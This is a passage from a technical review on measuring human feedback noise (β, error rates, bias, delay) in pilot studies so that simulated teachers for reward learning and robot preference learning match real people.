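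Missing answers also distort the measured bias. Suppose half of the robot's actions are optimal and an unbiased teacher responds to every second action. The teacher approves 25% of all actions, and the formula gives a bias of 0.375, which looks like a leaning toward disapproval. The simulator also defines bias differently from the measurement, as the probability of withholding one kind of feedback, so a simulated teacher biased toward approval sometimes stays silent when it should disapprove. A measured bias of 0.6 therefore can't be used directly as the simulator's setting.

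A deeper problem with strictness is that the printed formula measures how cleanly a teacher separates better actions from worse ones, and depends little on how good an action must be for the teacher to approve it. Each action gets a rank from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the formula averages the mean rank of the approved actions with one minus the mean rank of the disapproved ones. If a robot has five possible actions and uses them equally often, a teacher who approves only the best action gets (1 + 0.625) / 2 = 0.81. A teacher who approves everything except the worst action gets (0.625 + 1) / 2, which is also 0.81. Averaging the mean rank of the approved actions with the mean rank of the disapproved ones would distinguish the two teachers, at 0.69 and 0.31.

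The measured delay can't exceed the time between actions, because the formula attributes each press to the latest action. The team's robot arm began a new action about every 1.2 seconds, so a response that took 1.5 seconds would be recorded as a 0.3-second response to the next action. Huang and colleagues mention this assumption and say that most presses came sooner. The assumption would matter more with a faster robot or a slower person.

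### Which settings mattered to a simulated taxi

To see which of the five settings affect learning, Huang and colleagues trained a program to drive a taxi around a small grid and pick up and drop off a passenger. The program combined ordinary trial and error with TAMER, a method for learning from approval that can handle delayed feedback. They changed one setting at a time from the oracle's value and repeated each training run five times, each with 2,000 episodes.

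Lower frequency, longer delay and lower accuracy all slowed learning. Strictness made the largest difference to the final result. The taxi did clearly better with the oracle, which approved only the best action, than with any of the more lenient teachers. As the teacher accepted lower-ranked actions, the results worsened until the taxi could no longer learn the task.

Bias had surprisingly little effect. Only a teacher that never disapproved significantly hurt the taxi's performance. Huang and colleagues suspect that the small grid and long training hid the effect, because bias mattered much more during the first 250 episodes. For a robot task with only a few hundred answers, the results from those early episodes may be more relevant.

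Leniency does more damage than inaccuracy, probably because the taxi visits the same few squares over and over. Correct presses on other visits outweigh an occasional wrong one. A lenient teacher approves the same second-best action on every visit, so more visits don't help.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

A random error varies from one answer to the next. If a customer has a 30% chance of picking the wrong video each time, the majority of three answers to the same question is wrong 22% of the time, and the majority of nine 10% of the time. A systematic error recurs whenever the same question is asked. Someone who forgets the start of every video will overlook an early spill all nine times, and asking again only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

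A pilot can separate random errors from systematic ones by showing some pairs twice. If a participant makes random errors at a rate of 10%, the two answers to a repeated pair will differ 18% of the time. A participant who is wrong on 10% of the pairs but never contradicts an earlier answer has a systematic bias or wants something different from the true reward. The test is imperfect because people may remember and repeat their first answer.

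Most simulated teachers have only random noise, so it would be convenient if a suitable β could stand in for a systematic bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this with simulated people who demonstrated routes across its grid of colored squares. Each had one of three biases:

- Short-sighted people give too little weight to rewards that come later.
- Extreme-focused people judge a route mainly by its best single moment.
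- Optimistic people overestimate the chance that a move will turn out well. The same setting with a negative value makes them pessimistic.

Apart from the bias, every simulated person chose according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. One learner assumed β = 1, a second used a β fitted to earlier answers, and a third knew the exact bias.

The fitted β led to better routes than the default for short-sighted and extreme-focused people. It made no difference for optimistic people, and the routes got worse as the optimism or pessimism grew. Even where fitting helped, the learner that knew the bias often did much better. When the simulated people were both short-sighted and extreme-focused, the learner that assumed β = 1 lost 37% of the reward that a perfect learner would have gained over random movement. Fitting β cut the loss to 11%, and knowing the bias cut it to 5%, though the uncertainty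 in those two figures is larger than the difference between them.

Optimism is hard to replace with noise for two reasons. First, the best-fitting β varied a lot with the reward an optimistic person was pursuing, so a β measured on one reward was a poor estimate of the β for another. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β hardly varied. Second, under strong optimism, no combination of reward and β came close to reproducing the person's behavior.

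β was stable and the formula fitted well when the simulated people were so short-sighted that each step's reward counted only a tenth as much as the one before. But the learner still did worse than the one that knew the bias, because many different rewards explained the behavior about equally well. A pilot can therefore lead to the wrong reward even when the fitted formula predicts people's answers accurately.

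These results come mainly from demonstrations. For comparisons, the paper tested only short-sightedness, and a fitted β again helped substantially, though over a narrower range. Optimism shouldn't affect comparisons much, because both videos show the outcome.

Both papers model myopia with a discount factor γ, but the term means opposite things in them. Lee and colleagues' teacher gives less weight to the beginning of a clip, whereas a myopic person in the grid gives less weight to what comes later. Using a value of γ from one paper in the other's model would therefore discount the wrong end of the clip.

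The simulated people all had β = 1, yet fitting a different β improved the results, so the fitted value had absorbed some of the bias. A β estimated from real people in a pilot study will do the same. This may be harmless, or even useful, when β is the learner's assumed noise, since it only makes the learner more or less cautious. Using that β to set the simulator's noise is riskier, because the simulated teacher will make scattered random mistakes where real people make a consistent one. An algorithm that asks enough questions will average out the random mistakes in simulation, but the consistent mistake would remain with real people.

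### Errors that depend on how the clips look

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of an error depends on the reward gap, but a person watching two videos can't see that gap. Two clips may look nearly identical and still differ greatly in reward. Li and colleagues' examples include a soccer task in which the ball is barely visible, so a person can easily miss the detail that decides which clip is better.

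Li and colleagues (their study dates from January 2026) therefore tied wrong answers to other properties of the clips. In each condition they reversed a fixed share of the answers, from 10% to 40%, and varied only which pairs those answers came from. They tested several patterns:

- Similarity. Errors fall on clips whose recorded positions and movements are close together.
- Magnitude. Errors depend on how much the clips differ in one feature, such as the force in a robot's joints, on the theory that violent movement is hard to judge.
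- Uncertainty. Errors fall on pairs that the learner's current reward estimate rates as nearly equal. The reasoning is that a pair that is hard for the learner is often hard for a person too.
- Hybrid. Errors fall on pairs that combine uncertainty with similarity or magnitude.

The pattern of errors often mattered as much as how many there were. With 40% of the answers wrong, RIME, the algorithm designed to withstand errors, scored 120 on Walker when the errors were spread evenly and 360 when they fell on similar clips. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure, RIME scored 309 with evenly spread errors and 2 with errors on uncertain pairs.

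HalfCheetah is also where RIME lost most clearly to PEBBLE, which has no defense against wrong answers.

| Where the wrong answers fall (HalfCheetah) | RIME, 30% wrong | PEBBLE, 30% wrong | RIME, 40% wrong | PEBBLE, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all pairs | 473 | 466 | 309 | 234 |
| Pairs that differ in joint force | 440 | 307 | 114 | 135 |
| Uncertain pairs | 182 | 322 | 2 | 188 |
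| Pairs both uncertain and similar | 295 | 514 | 0 | 280 |

One possible explanation is RIME's filter for improbable answers. When the current reward estimate rates two clips as nearly equal, neither answer looks improbable, so wrong answers on those pairs pass the filter. Errors that go with large joint forces share a feature, which Li and colleagues think makes them easier to detect.

Li and colleagues' broader claim, that RIME loses to algorithms without a defense in most settings, should be read with care. They support it by counting how often RIME failed to come first among four algorithms, which was 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But four equally good algorithms would each fail to come first 75% of the time, and RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. In a direct comparison of the paper's scores under errors that depend on the clips, PEBBLE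 beat RIME in 18 of 28 conditions on HalfCheetah, but in only 8 of 28 on Walker and 4 of 28 on Quadruped. Each score is an average of five runs with a wide spread, so many of these individual wins could be luck.

RIME's weakness therefore seems real but specific to some tasks and patterns. Whether it matters in practice depends on where people make errors, and the study had no human participants. The closest evidence comes from the vision-language models, which made most of their mistakes on similar images.

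A pilot could supply the missing evidence with fairly little effort. If researchers record the reward gap and visual similarity of every pair, they can check which better predicts the participants' errors. The most useful pairs are those for which the two measures predict different error rates, such as videos that look alike but have a large reward gap. Errors on pairs the learner is uncertain about are harder to study, because that uncertainty depends on the particular learner and changes as it trains. Researchers would have to run that learner during the pilot or reconstruct its estimates afterward.

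### One noise setting for six kinds of feedback

A robot that accepts ratings, demonstrations and comparisons needs a simulated teacher that can make mistakes in all three. Reversing the answer can simulate a mistake in a comparison, but it doesn't make sense for a rating from 1 to 10. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* therefore adds noise to the quantities from which the simulated teacher computes its feedback, and sets the amount of noise with a single number.

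For ratings, the program adds a random amount from a bell curve whose standard deviation is 10 times the noise setting, so a setting of 0.1 typically moves a rating by about one point. For comparisons, it adds noise to each clip's reward and picks the clip with the higher result. Errors become less common as the gap between the rewards grows, much as they do under the Bradley–Terry formula. For descriptions, in which the teacher assigns a value to a group of similar situations, the noise is proportional to the range of those values. For demonstrations, the program adds noise to the recorded positions and actions in proportion to how much each normally varies.

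This made it possible to compare how well the types of feedback withstand noise. On HalfCheetah and Walker, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward as noise increased than those learned from descriptions. Rewards learned from demonstrations changed less, but agreed less with the true reward to begin with. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agent's final behavior, particularly with corrections, where the teacher supplies a better version of what the agent did. The paper attributes this improvement to noise mostly affecting near-equal pairs, which pushes the learner to rely on clearer differences.

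However, people may find some types of feedback harder to give than others, even if the simulation uses the same noise setting for all of them. Someone may compare two videos almost perfectly and still be unable to steer a robot arm. The ranking of feedback types could change if each type had as much noise as people actually produce when giving it. The paper recommends studies with people to find a suitable noise level for each type.

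The paper calls its noise setting β. Feedback is perfect at β = 0 and larger values add more error, which is the reverse of how the ordinary rationality coefficient works. The paper also uses β for that coefficient in its formula for the learner. Li and colleagues use β for a third quantity, which scales how strongly differences in joint force affect the chance of an error. Anyone taking a value of β from a published simulation should first check whether raising it makes the teacher better or worse.

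## Estimating the noise from participants' answers

Researchers can count a participant's errors only if they know the right answers, which they can ensure by telling participants which reward to pursue. If participants follow their own preferences instead, the researchers have to work out from the same answers both what each person wants and how reliably that person reports it.

### Counting errors against an assigned reward

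In a drink-robot pilot, the researchers might give each participant a card describing an invented customer. To this customer, orange juice is worth 3 points more than milk, carrying the drink over the pan subtracts 2 points, and a slightly quicker arm adds 0.2 points. The participant answers comparisons for this customer, so every pair has a right answer and a known reward gap.

The usual way to turn the answers into a β is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the β that makes the recorded answers most probable. Suppose a participant answers 20 comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1, and gets 16 right. Under the Bradley–Terry formula the chance of a right answer is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), and the probability of this record is

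p^16 × (1 − p)^4

This is largest when p equals the observed share of right answers, 0.8. Solving for β gives

β = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If the gap had been 2 in every pair, the same 16 right answers would give a β of 0.69, because the formula multiplies β by the gap.

Other values of β explain the same record nearly as well:

| β | Chance of a right answer | Probability of the record, relative to the best β |
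|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.77 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The 95% confidence interval for this participant's share of correct answers runs from 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a β between about 0.25 and 2.8.

The pairs in a real pilot have different gaps, so β can't be found with a single division. The best β is the one for which the formula correctly predicts the sum of the gaps on the pairs that the participant got right. Suppose a participant sees ten pairs at each of the gaps 0.5, 1 and 2, and gets 6, 7 and 9 right. The gaps on the correct pairs add up to 3 + 7 + 18 = 28. The formula predicts 23.7 for β = 0.5, 28.04 for β = 1 and 32.1 for β = 2, so the estimate is just under 1.

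An error lowers the estimate of β more when the pair has a wide gap. One more error on a pair with a gap of 0.5 would lower this participant's β from 0.99 to 0.92, but one more error on a pair with a gap of 2 would lower it to 0.74. A single accidental slip on an obvious pair can therefore make someone look much less discerning than they are. Fitting the flat error rate ε together with β reduces this problem, but only if the pilot includes several gaps. If every pair has a gap of 1, β = 1.39 without slips and β = 2 with a slip rate of about 11% both predict 80% right answers, and collecting more answers at that gap could not distinguish them.

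### When a participant makes no errors

If the participant gets all 20 comparisons right, the probability of those answers is p^20. That probability keeps rising as β grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of β is infinite and the simulated teacher becomes an oracle.

However, 20 right answers are weak evidence that a participant never makes errors. Someone with a 14% error rate would get 20 in a row right about 5% of the time, since 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05. At a gap of 1, that error rate corresponds to β = 1.8, which is not far above the 1.39 estimated for the participant who made four errors.

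A prior keeps the estimate finite. It is a probability distribution over β that the researchers choose before they see the answers, and it makes extreme values less plausible. The simplest version adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. The perfect participant then has 21 right out of 22, and β = ln 21 ≈ 3.0. For the participant with 16 right answers, the estimate falls only slightly, from 1.39 to ln(17/5) ≈ 1.2.

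The prior affects the estimate much more for the participant who made no errors. If the researchers add half an imaginary answer of each kind instead of a whole one, that participant's β rises from 3.0 to 3.7, while the other's rises only from 1.2 to 1.3. Answers without errors only make low values of β unlikely, so how high the estimate goes depends on the prior. It would be sensible to run the simulation with more than one estimate of that participant's β. Better still, the pilot could include pairs hard enough for everyone to get some wrong.

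### Seven people on a colored grid

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tests this procedure with seven real people, aged 21 to 58. They worked with the same grid of colored squares as the simulated people. The screen listed the value of each color, and reaching the goal in the corner earned a bonus of 250. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five such rewards.

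The team deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants used the arrow keys to steer a marker that moved six squares a second and kept going in its last direction if they pressed nothing. They had unlimited time for the comparisons, and saw both routes drawn on the grid with the number of steps each route took on each color.

To test whether a fitted β helps, the team held back one reward at a time. They fitted β to a person's 20 demonstrations and 20 comparisons for the other four rewards. They then inferred the fifth reward from the person's answers for it, once with the fitted β and once with β = 1. Seven people and five rewards gave 35 trials. In one version, an algorithm also chose whether to use a demonstration or a comparison.

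| Answers used to infer the fifth reward | Fitted β against β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Algorithm chooses between them | Better | 0.0001 |

The clearest benefit came when the algorithm could choose which type of feedback to request, probably because an algorithm that overestimates people's skill with the arrow keys requests too many demonstrations.

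*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* computes its error bars over 35 trials, but each person contributed five of them, and any two fits for the same person share 15 of their 20 answers. If the significance tests also treat the trials as independent, the p-values are too low. The result for demonstrations might not stay significant under a test that accounts for this overlap, while the result for the choosing algorithm is more likely to.

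Comparisons are still worth calibrating, even though participants answered them almost perfectly. Assuming β = 1 does a learner little harm when people are more reliable than that, but a simulator with β = 1 could make errors on close pairs that these participants did not make. Participants could also work out the right answer by multiplying the step counts by the color values, so their comparisons measure arithmetic and attention and are little evidence of how well people judge two videos by eye.

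The same paper reports that, for comparisons, its fitting procedure recovered simulated people's β with a mean error of 0.06. Twenty comparisons can't give that accuracy for every β, because even with ideally chosen gaps they leave a standard error of about a third of β, or roughly 0.3 when β is 1. The reported figure presumably comes from low values of β or from more answers.

### People may treat an assigned reward differently

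A participant answering for an invented customer may not behave like a customer ordering a drink. Someone who forgets that a quicker arm is worth 0.2 points will make errors they would never make about their own preferences. But a card with numbers on it could also make people more consistent than they are about their own vague preferences, so the noise estimate could be too high or too low.

The grid study showed that β carries over from some assigned rewards to the fifth, which was also assigned, but nobody checked whether it carries over to what participants themselves want.

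The team acknowledges that its experiments assume researchers can "incept" a reward into someone's head. It replies that it deliberately chose a simple procedure to find out whether a good estimate of β matters at all. It cites an earlier study in which this kind of calibration worked with people in a driving simulator, but concedes that it may be difficult elsewhere. It also points out that researchers could fit β without knowing the reward, by averaging over the rewards a person might have. This is a fair defense of the study, but for a pilot, β is the result that matters, so the objection stands until somebody compares assigned rewards with people's own.

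In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) worry that one calibration at the start of a session may not be enough. They list several things that could affect the quality of feedback, including the task, how far training has progressed, what the person knows and how much effort the questions take. Their software can insert questions with a known reward into a session, or repeat earlier questions to check consistency. They also sketch a β with a separate part for each influence, but say that estimating all the parts is generally infeasible. These were proposals for experiments, and the team had not yet tried the software in a large study with people.

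Mixing in known-reward questions would be awkward with the drink robot, because participants would have to keep switching between the wishes on the card and their own. Researchers could instead use pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a robot that hits the pan and one that doesn't. These pairs need no card, but they all have wide gaps, so they help researchers estimate ε and are of very little use for estimating β.

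### Inferring the reward and the noise together

When participants follow their own preferences, a choice of milk over juice might be an error or might mean that the person likes milk. Researchers can only distinguish the two from the pattern of many answers. They look for the reward that best fits a person's answers and treat whatever it can't explain as noise.

A flexible reward can also fit random answers. Suppose a participant tosses a coin for every answer, and the researchers fit a reward with eight independent weights. If the questions have no special structure, there is a 98% chance that some set of weights matches the first ten answers perfectly. With 20 answers, the chance is still 18%. When a perfect match exists, the maximum-likelihood estimate of β is infinite, even though the participant was guessing.

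To guard against this, the researchers fit the reward to some of a person's answers and then check how well it predicts the held-out ones. However well the weights match the coin-tosser's first ten answers, they will predict only about half of the next ten correctly.

Several researchers estimate β instead of assuming that it is known. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), which is about choosing between teachers who differ in reliability and cost, gives a procedure for estimating a teacher's β. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, derives a way to choose questions when β is unknown. The robot keeps joint beliefs about β and the reward, and picks the question that should reveal the most about the reward. This takes much more computation than using a fixed β, because the software needs a separate sample of possible rewards for each β it considers.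 Choosing questions to learn about both β and the reward is simpler, but some questions then help estimate β when the robot only needs the reward.

### A slider and three pilot participants

Wilde and colleagues set the noise for their drink-robot studies with a pilot in which people followed their own preferences. Their slider runs from −1 to 1, and their model of a customer starts from the largest reward gap that any two of the robot's movements can have for that person. The customer pushes the slider all the way to one side once the gap reaches a certain share, α, of this maximum. For smaller gaps,

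slider position = reward gap / (α × largest gap)

The model then adds a random error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and rounds the result to the nearest notch. The notches were 0.1 apart in the studies with people.

For example, if the largest gap is 6 and α is 0.5, the customer gives the strongest possible answer whenever the gap is 3 or more. A gap of 1.5 puts the slider at 0.5 before the random error is added. The next table shows how often the error moves the slider to the wrong side of the middle for three values of σ.

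| Position without error | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 20% | 24% |
| 0.5 | Almost never | 3% | 6% |
| 0.8 | Almost never | 0.2% | 0.8% |

As with β, errors become rarer as the gap widens, but only until the gap is wide enough to put the slider at its end, because the position can't go any further.

The pilot had three participants, all men, aged 27 to 40. Each answered 30 randomly generated questions, 20 with the slider and 10 with a choice of left, right or about equal. The team then tried values of σ from 0.05 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05. For each value, it inferred each person's reward from 10 slider answers and the 10 choices, and calculated how probable the remaining 10 slider answers were under that reward and the same σ. These remaining answers were most probable at σ = 0.35.

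This kind of score penalizes values that are too low or too high. For example, one held-out answer might miss the predicted position by 0.1 and another by 0.5. The numbers below are the heights of the bell curve at each miss, so they can exceed 1.

| σ | Miss of 0.1 | Miss of 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.42 | 0.000015 | 0.00004 |
| 0.35 | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

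With σ = 0.10, the large miss is nearly impossible under the model, and with σ = 1.00, the model spreads its probability so widely that it assigns a low probability density even to the small miss.

The pilot's figure of 0.35 is rough. Thirty held-out answers would leave a standard error of about 0.05 even if the team had known everyone's reward exactly, and three participants are weak evidence of how others would answer. The team also used the same σ for the slider and the three-way choice, although people may be more precise with one than the other.

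The pilot's σ served only as the learner's assumed noise in the two later studies, which had 18 and 14 participants. The main simulations used σ = 0.1, so their simulated customers were much more reliable than the pilot suggested. Some simulations in the appendix used 0.3. When the errorless position was 0.2, customers in the main simulations picked the wrong side 0.6% of the time, while customers with the pilot's σ would have picked it 24% of the time.

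### Signs that the model itself was wrong

In the later studies, each participant answered ten questions per method. The team then scored the learned reward by the log probability it assigned to ten further slider answers, with scores closer to zero being better. In the first study, the slider scored −29.7 with informative questions picked by the algorithm and −36.2 with random ones, while the three-way choice scored −51.2 with random questions. In the second study, which used informative questions for both formats, the slider scored −28.8 and the three-way choice scored −46.0.

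All of these differences were statistically significant, so rewards learned from the slider predicted people's answers better than rewards learned from the choice. But the predictions were still poor. The slider has 21 positions, and a program that gave each one the same probability would score 10 × ln(1/21) = −30.4, assuming that the scores use natural logarithms. The best learned rewards did only slightly better than this, and the others did worse. The robot's behavior was less affected, and participants gave the movement it learned from the informative slider questions an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 in the first study and 4.5 in the second.

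Wilde and colleagues take the high estimate of σ as a sign that their model of the customer may be inaccurate. They suggest learning σ during the interaction, or dropping the assumption that slider errors follow a bell curve.

A wrong model would raise σ. One customer may care about something that the eight features leave out, such as how smoothly the arm moves. Another may use only the two ends and the middle of the slider. Even if each customer's answers were perfectly consistent, they would land far from the predicted positions, and the fit would count the difference as random error.

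An inflated σ does less harm as the learner's assumed noise than in a simulator, where it would make steady customers erratic. The same is true of a β that has absorbed a systematic bias: it does less harm in the learner than in the simulator.

### Noise and the scale of the reward

With ordinary comparisons, an unknown reward causes a further problem. Since only the product of β and the reward gap matters, doubling every weight and halving β changes no answer. The customer on the card could equally well have any of these descriptions:

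| Scale of the weights | Juice over milk | Behind the pan | Quicker arm | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As on the card | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Everything doubled | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| Squared weights sum to 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 3.6 |

All four customers have the same chance of error on every pair, so even unlimited comparisons couldn't show which row is the true one, and it isn't clear that the question is meaningful.

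Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by a rule. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that the ambiguity disappears if the weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. It expresses noise as a "temperature" of 1/β, so a higher temperature means more errors. In the colored-grid experiments, the squared weights had to sum to 1. An assigned reward needs no extra rule because the numbers on the card already set the scale. If researchers average over possible rewards instead, the distribution they choose sets the scale, and halving all the reward weights in that distribution doubles the estimated β.

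The simulator has to scale the weights by the same rule used to estimate β. Suppose a pilot finds β = 3.6 with squared weights that sum to 1, but the experimenter then simulates customers whose unsquared weights sum to 1. For the customer in the table, the error rate on pairs that differ only in the pan would rise from 12% to 20%. Comparing error rates on a few example pairs before and after moving the estimate into the simulator would catch the mistake.

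Even with a scale rule, the pairs must together vary every feature in the reward, as *The Missing Coefficients* also notes. If both videos in every pair show the same drink, the answers contain no information about juice. For models that give each video its own score instead of using features, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives two conditions. First, a rule must fix the zero point, because adding 10 to every score doesn't change the gaps between them. Second, a chain of comparisons must connect all the videos. If people compare juice videos only with each other and milk videos only with each other, the scores of the two groups have no common zero point.

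The slider avoids the trade-off between noise and reward scale. Doubling every weight doubles both the reward gap and the largest gap, so the slider position doesn't change, and σ is measured in slider units. But σ alone doesn't determine how often someone is wrong. With σ = 0.35 and a gap a quarter of the largest possible, a customer with α = 1 lands on the wrong side of the slider 20% of the time, and one with α = 0.5 only 6% of the time. A simulation that uses σ from a pilot should also use the pilot's α.

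### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions measure inconsistency directly, without any assumption about the reward. If a person has a chance e of picking the worse video in some pair, and the two answers are independent, they will differ with probability

d = 2 × e × (1 − e)

Researchers can turn this around to get

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If the two answers differ 32% of the time, for example, the error rate is 20%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the product of β and the reward gap is then ln 4, or about 1.39. Repeated questions don't separate β from the gap, because the scale problem applies to them as well.

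The calculation also has to assume that people pick the better video more often than not, because an error rate of 80% would produce the same 32%. Bıyık points out that the usual models of comparisons all make this assumption. He cites evidence that people can be consistently wrong when a choice involves risk, even with only two options.

Pooling pairs of different difficulty causes another error, because it makes the formula underestimate the average error rate. Suppose half of the repeated pairs have a gap of 0.2 and half have a gap of 5, and the participant has β = 1. The true average error rate is 23%. The two answers will differ on about 25% of the pairs, from which the formula estimates an error rate of only 15%. Researchers should therefore repeat each pair many times, which is tedious for participants, or group pairs of similar difficulty before applying the formula.

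For the slider, repeating questions could show how much of the 0.35 was random error. If all of it was, two answers to the same question should typically differ by 0.35 × √2, or about 0.5. If they differed by only 0.14, the random error would be 0.1, and nearly all the rest would come from a model that didn't fit the person. The pilot couldn't separate the two because its questions were randomly generated, with no planned repeats.

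Knowing exactly how often people choose each video in a pair doesn't identify the reward if some pairs are harder to judge than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for a model in which every pair has its own β. With suitable values of β, any reward that ranks the more popular option higher in every pair can reproduce all the choice frequencies exactly.

The paper also gives an example in which the ordinary formula, with one β for all pairs, gets the order wrong. Suppose a customer picks video A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, so it should rank first. The best Bradley–Terry fit instead ranks B slightly above A and predicts that A will beat B only 47% of the time, because B's clear win over C outweighs A's two narrow ones. But that clear win may only mean that B and C looked very different,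 which made the better one easy to spot. More repeats would make the percentages more precise without changing the result.

With an assigned reward, the researchers know the gap in every pair, so they can check whether pairs with equal gaps have equal error rates. If they don't, a single β is the wrong model. To test the objection to assigned rewards, the researchers can show the same participants a set of repeated pairs twice, once with the card and once with the instruction to follow their own taste. If people contradict themselves about equally often both times, an error rate measured with the card is a more plausible guide to how they answer for themselves. Even then, the two sets of answers won't match exactly, because a pair that is easy for the invented customer may be a close call for the participant.

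## Planning the pilot session

Researchers can't repair some omissions in a pilot, such as the lack of repeated questions in the one by Wilde and colleagues, once the participants have gone home. It helps to start from the large experiment and work backward through five decisions:

1. Which settings will the simulated teacher have? If simulated customers will compare videos, the pilot has to supply β and ε. It only needs to measure delay if the robot keeps acting while it waits for an answer.
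2. Which feedback type and interface? Participants should give the same kind of feedback, on the same screen, as the people in the final test. A β measured with comparisons says little about demonstrations.
3. Which behaviors will participants see? The large experiment will show simulated customers everything from a clumsy beginner to a nearly finished robot, so the pilot needs both.
4. How many answers? There should be enough to estimate each setting, but not so many that tiredness becomes the main source of error.
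5. Who takes part? The best participants are the kind of people who will later teach the robot. Researchers are a poor substitute. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model project in which freelance workers agreed with the researchers on 38% of judgments in one task and 46% in another.

### Twenty minutes with a robot arm

The robot-arm study by Huang and colleagues shows how these decisions fit together. The arm held a plastic cup and had to lower it over a small, stationary, ball-shaped robot. At each step, the arm could move in one of four directions or put the cup down. Participants pressed one button on a game controller to approve and another to disapprove.

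The team recruited 24 people aged 18 to 34 from a university campus and paid each of them $35 for about an hour and a half. Nearly all had little or no experience with robots. The session had five parts:

1. Participants signed a consent form and answered questions about their background.
2. They filled in a questionnaire on teaching styles and discussed whether they would treat a robot pupil differently from a human one.
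3. They practiced for 10 minutes, then gave feedback on 10 trials for 20 minutes.
4. They adjusted sliders until a simulated teacher gave feedback the way they thought they had.
5. They explained their choices in an interview.

The team excluded two people who hadn't followed the instructions and analyzed the other 22.

Each trial was one of five recordings, so differences between participants can't come from some of them having seen a better robot. With ten trials and only five recordings, participants must have seen some recordings more than once, so the data could show whether a person approved the same action each time. The paper doesn't report this and leaves changes in a person's feedback to future work.

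About half the participants let some actions pass without a response. (The paper reports 51%, which isn't possible with 22 people.) Everyone took some time to respond, and people's answers were less accurate than the oracle's. Frequency, delay and accuracy varied more between people than bias and strictness did.

About 90% of participants leaned slightly toward approval. Missing responses push the measured bias toward disapproval, so the real bias was probably stronger. Most strictness values were between 0.5 and 0.7, which Huang and colleagues interpret as leniency. But their formula gives an average of 0.5 for someone who presses buttons at random, whatever the robot does, so the low values could also come from people who had trouble telling good moves from bad ones.

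### What people know about their own feedback

The sliders were used to test an easier way to get the settings, asking people for them. Participants watched the arm repeat the task and the simulated teacher's feedback on a screen, and changed the five settings until they were satisfied.

Many participants described themselves as close to perfect. Seven of the 22 set their delay to a hundredth of a second or less, and eight set their accuracy to at least 99%. However, the sliders started at the oracle's values, so some people may have barely moved them. Random starting positions would have avoided this.

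Huang and colleagues then compared each slider value with the value they had measured from the same person's button presses. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the two sets of values put the participants in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column of the table adds an approximate 95% interval for 22 people.

| Setting | ρ | p-value | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
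| Bias | 0.634 | 0.002 | 0.29 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 0.332 | 0.131 | −0.10 to 0.66 |
| Strictness | −0.011 | 0.962 | −0.43 to 0.41 |
| Delay | −0.154 | 0.494 | −0.54 to 0.29 |

Only bias shows a clear match, and that test compares the order of the participants rather than their values, so it doesn't justify copying anyone's slider setting into a simulator. The study is too small to rule out a moderate match for accuracy. The team didn't test frequency because the slider couldn't go below one response per action and five people said they might have chosen a lower setting.

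Participants found bias and strictness slightly harder to adjust than the other settings, but bias was the only one they set correctly. So people's sense of how easy a slider is to adjust seems to be a poor guide to how accurately they set it.

Self-reports are more useful for finding out what the simulated teacher is missing. The complaint about the frequency slider showed that its range was too narrow. Another participant tolerated failed catches at first but became stricter as the robot seemed to improve, a change that no fixed strictness value can reproduce. Researchers can use sliders and interviews to decide which settings to include, and recorded answers to decide their values.

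### Other ways to measure people first

Few recent studies run a separate experiment to set a simulator's noise. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026), a cognitive science paper on how people predict the path of a ball, is an exception. The team recruited 50 people online and asked them how likely the ball was to hit a particular object. The task took a median of 13 minutes and paid $3.50. The team then set the noise in a program that imitates these predictions, choosing the level that gave the highest correlation between the program's probabilities and people's answers.

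This design is cheap, but correlation is the wrong target for a simulated teacher, which has to be wrong as often as people are. A program whose probabilities run from 10% to 30% can correlate perfectly with people whose estimates run from 20% to 90%. Maximum likelihood penalizes this kind of mismatch.

Candon, Zhang and colleagues instead used the start of each person's main session for calibration in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026). Twenty-one people made pizzas with a robot arm that passed them ingredients. They could press one button to approve of what the robot did and another to disapprove. Each person first made a practice pizza, from which the team fitted one β for the button presses and another for the person's own actions. After the sessions, the team used these values to infer each person's preferences from the next three pizzas. Each session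 took about 45 minutes.

This method needs no extra participants and gives each person their own β. But a single pizza yields few answers, all while the person is still learning the task. The values also come too late for the team's earlier simulations. The simulated person pressed a button at every step and always pressed the right one, whereas the real participants got occasional reminders from a second robot to give feedback. The team could have used a pilot before the simulations to set a realistic feedback frequency.

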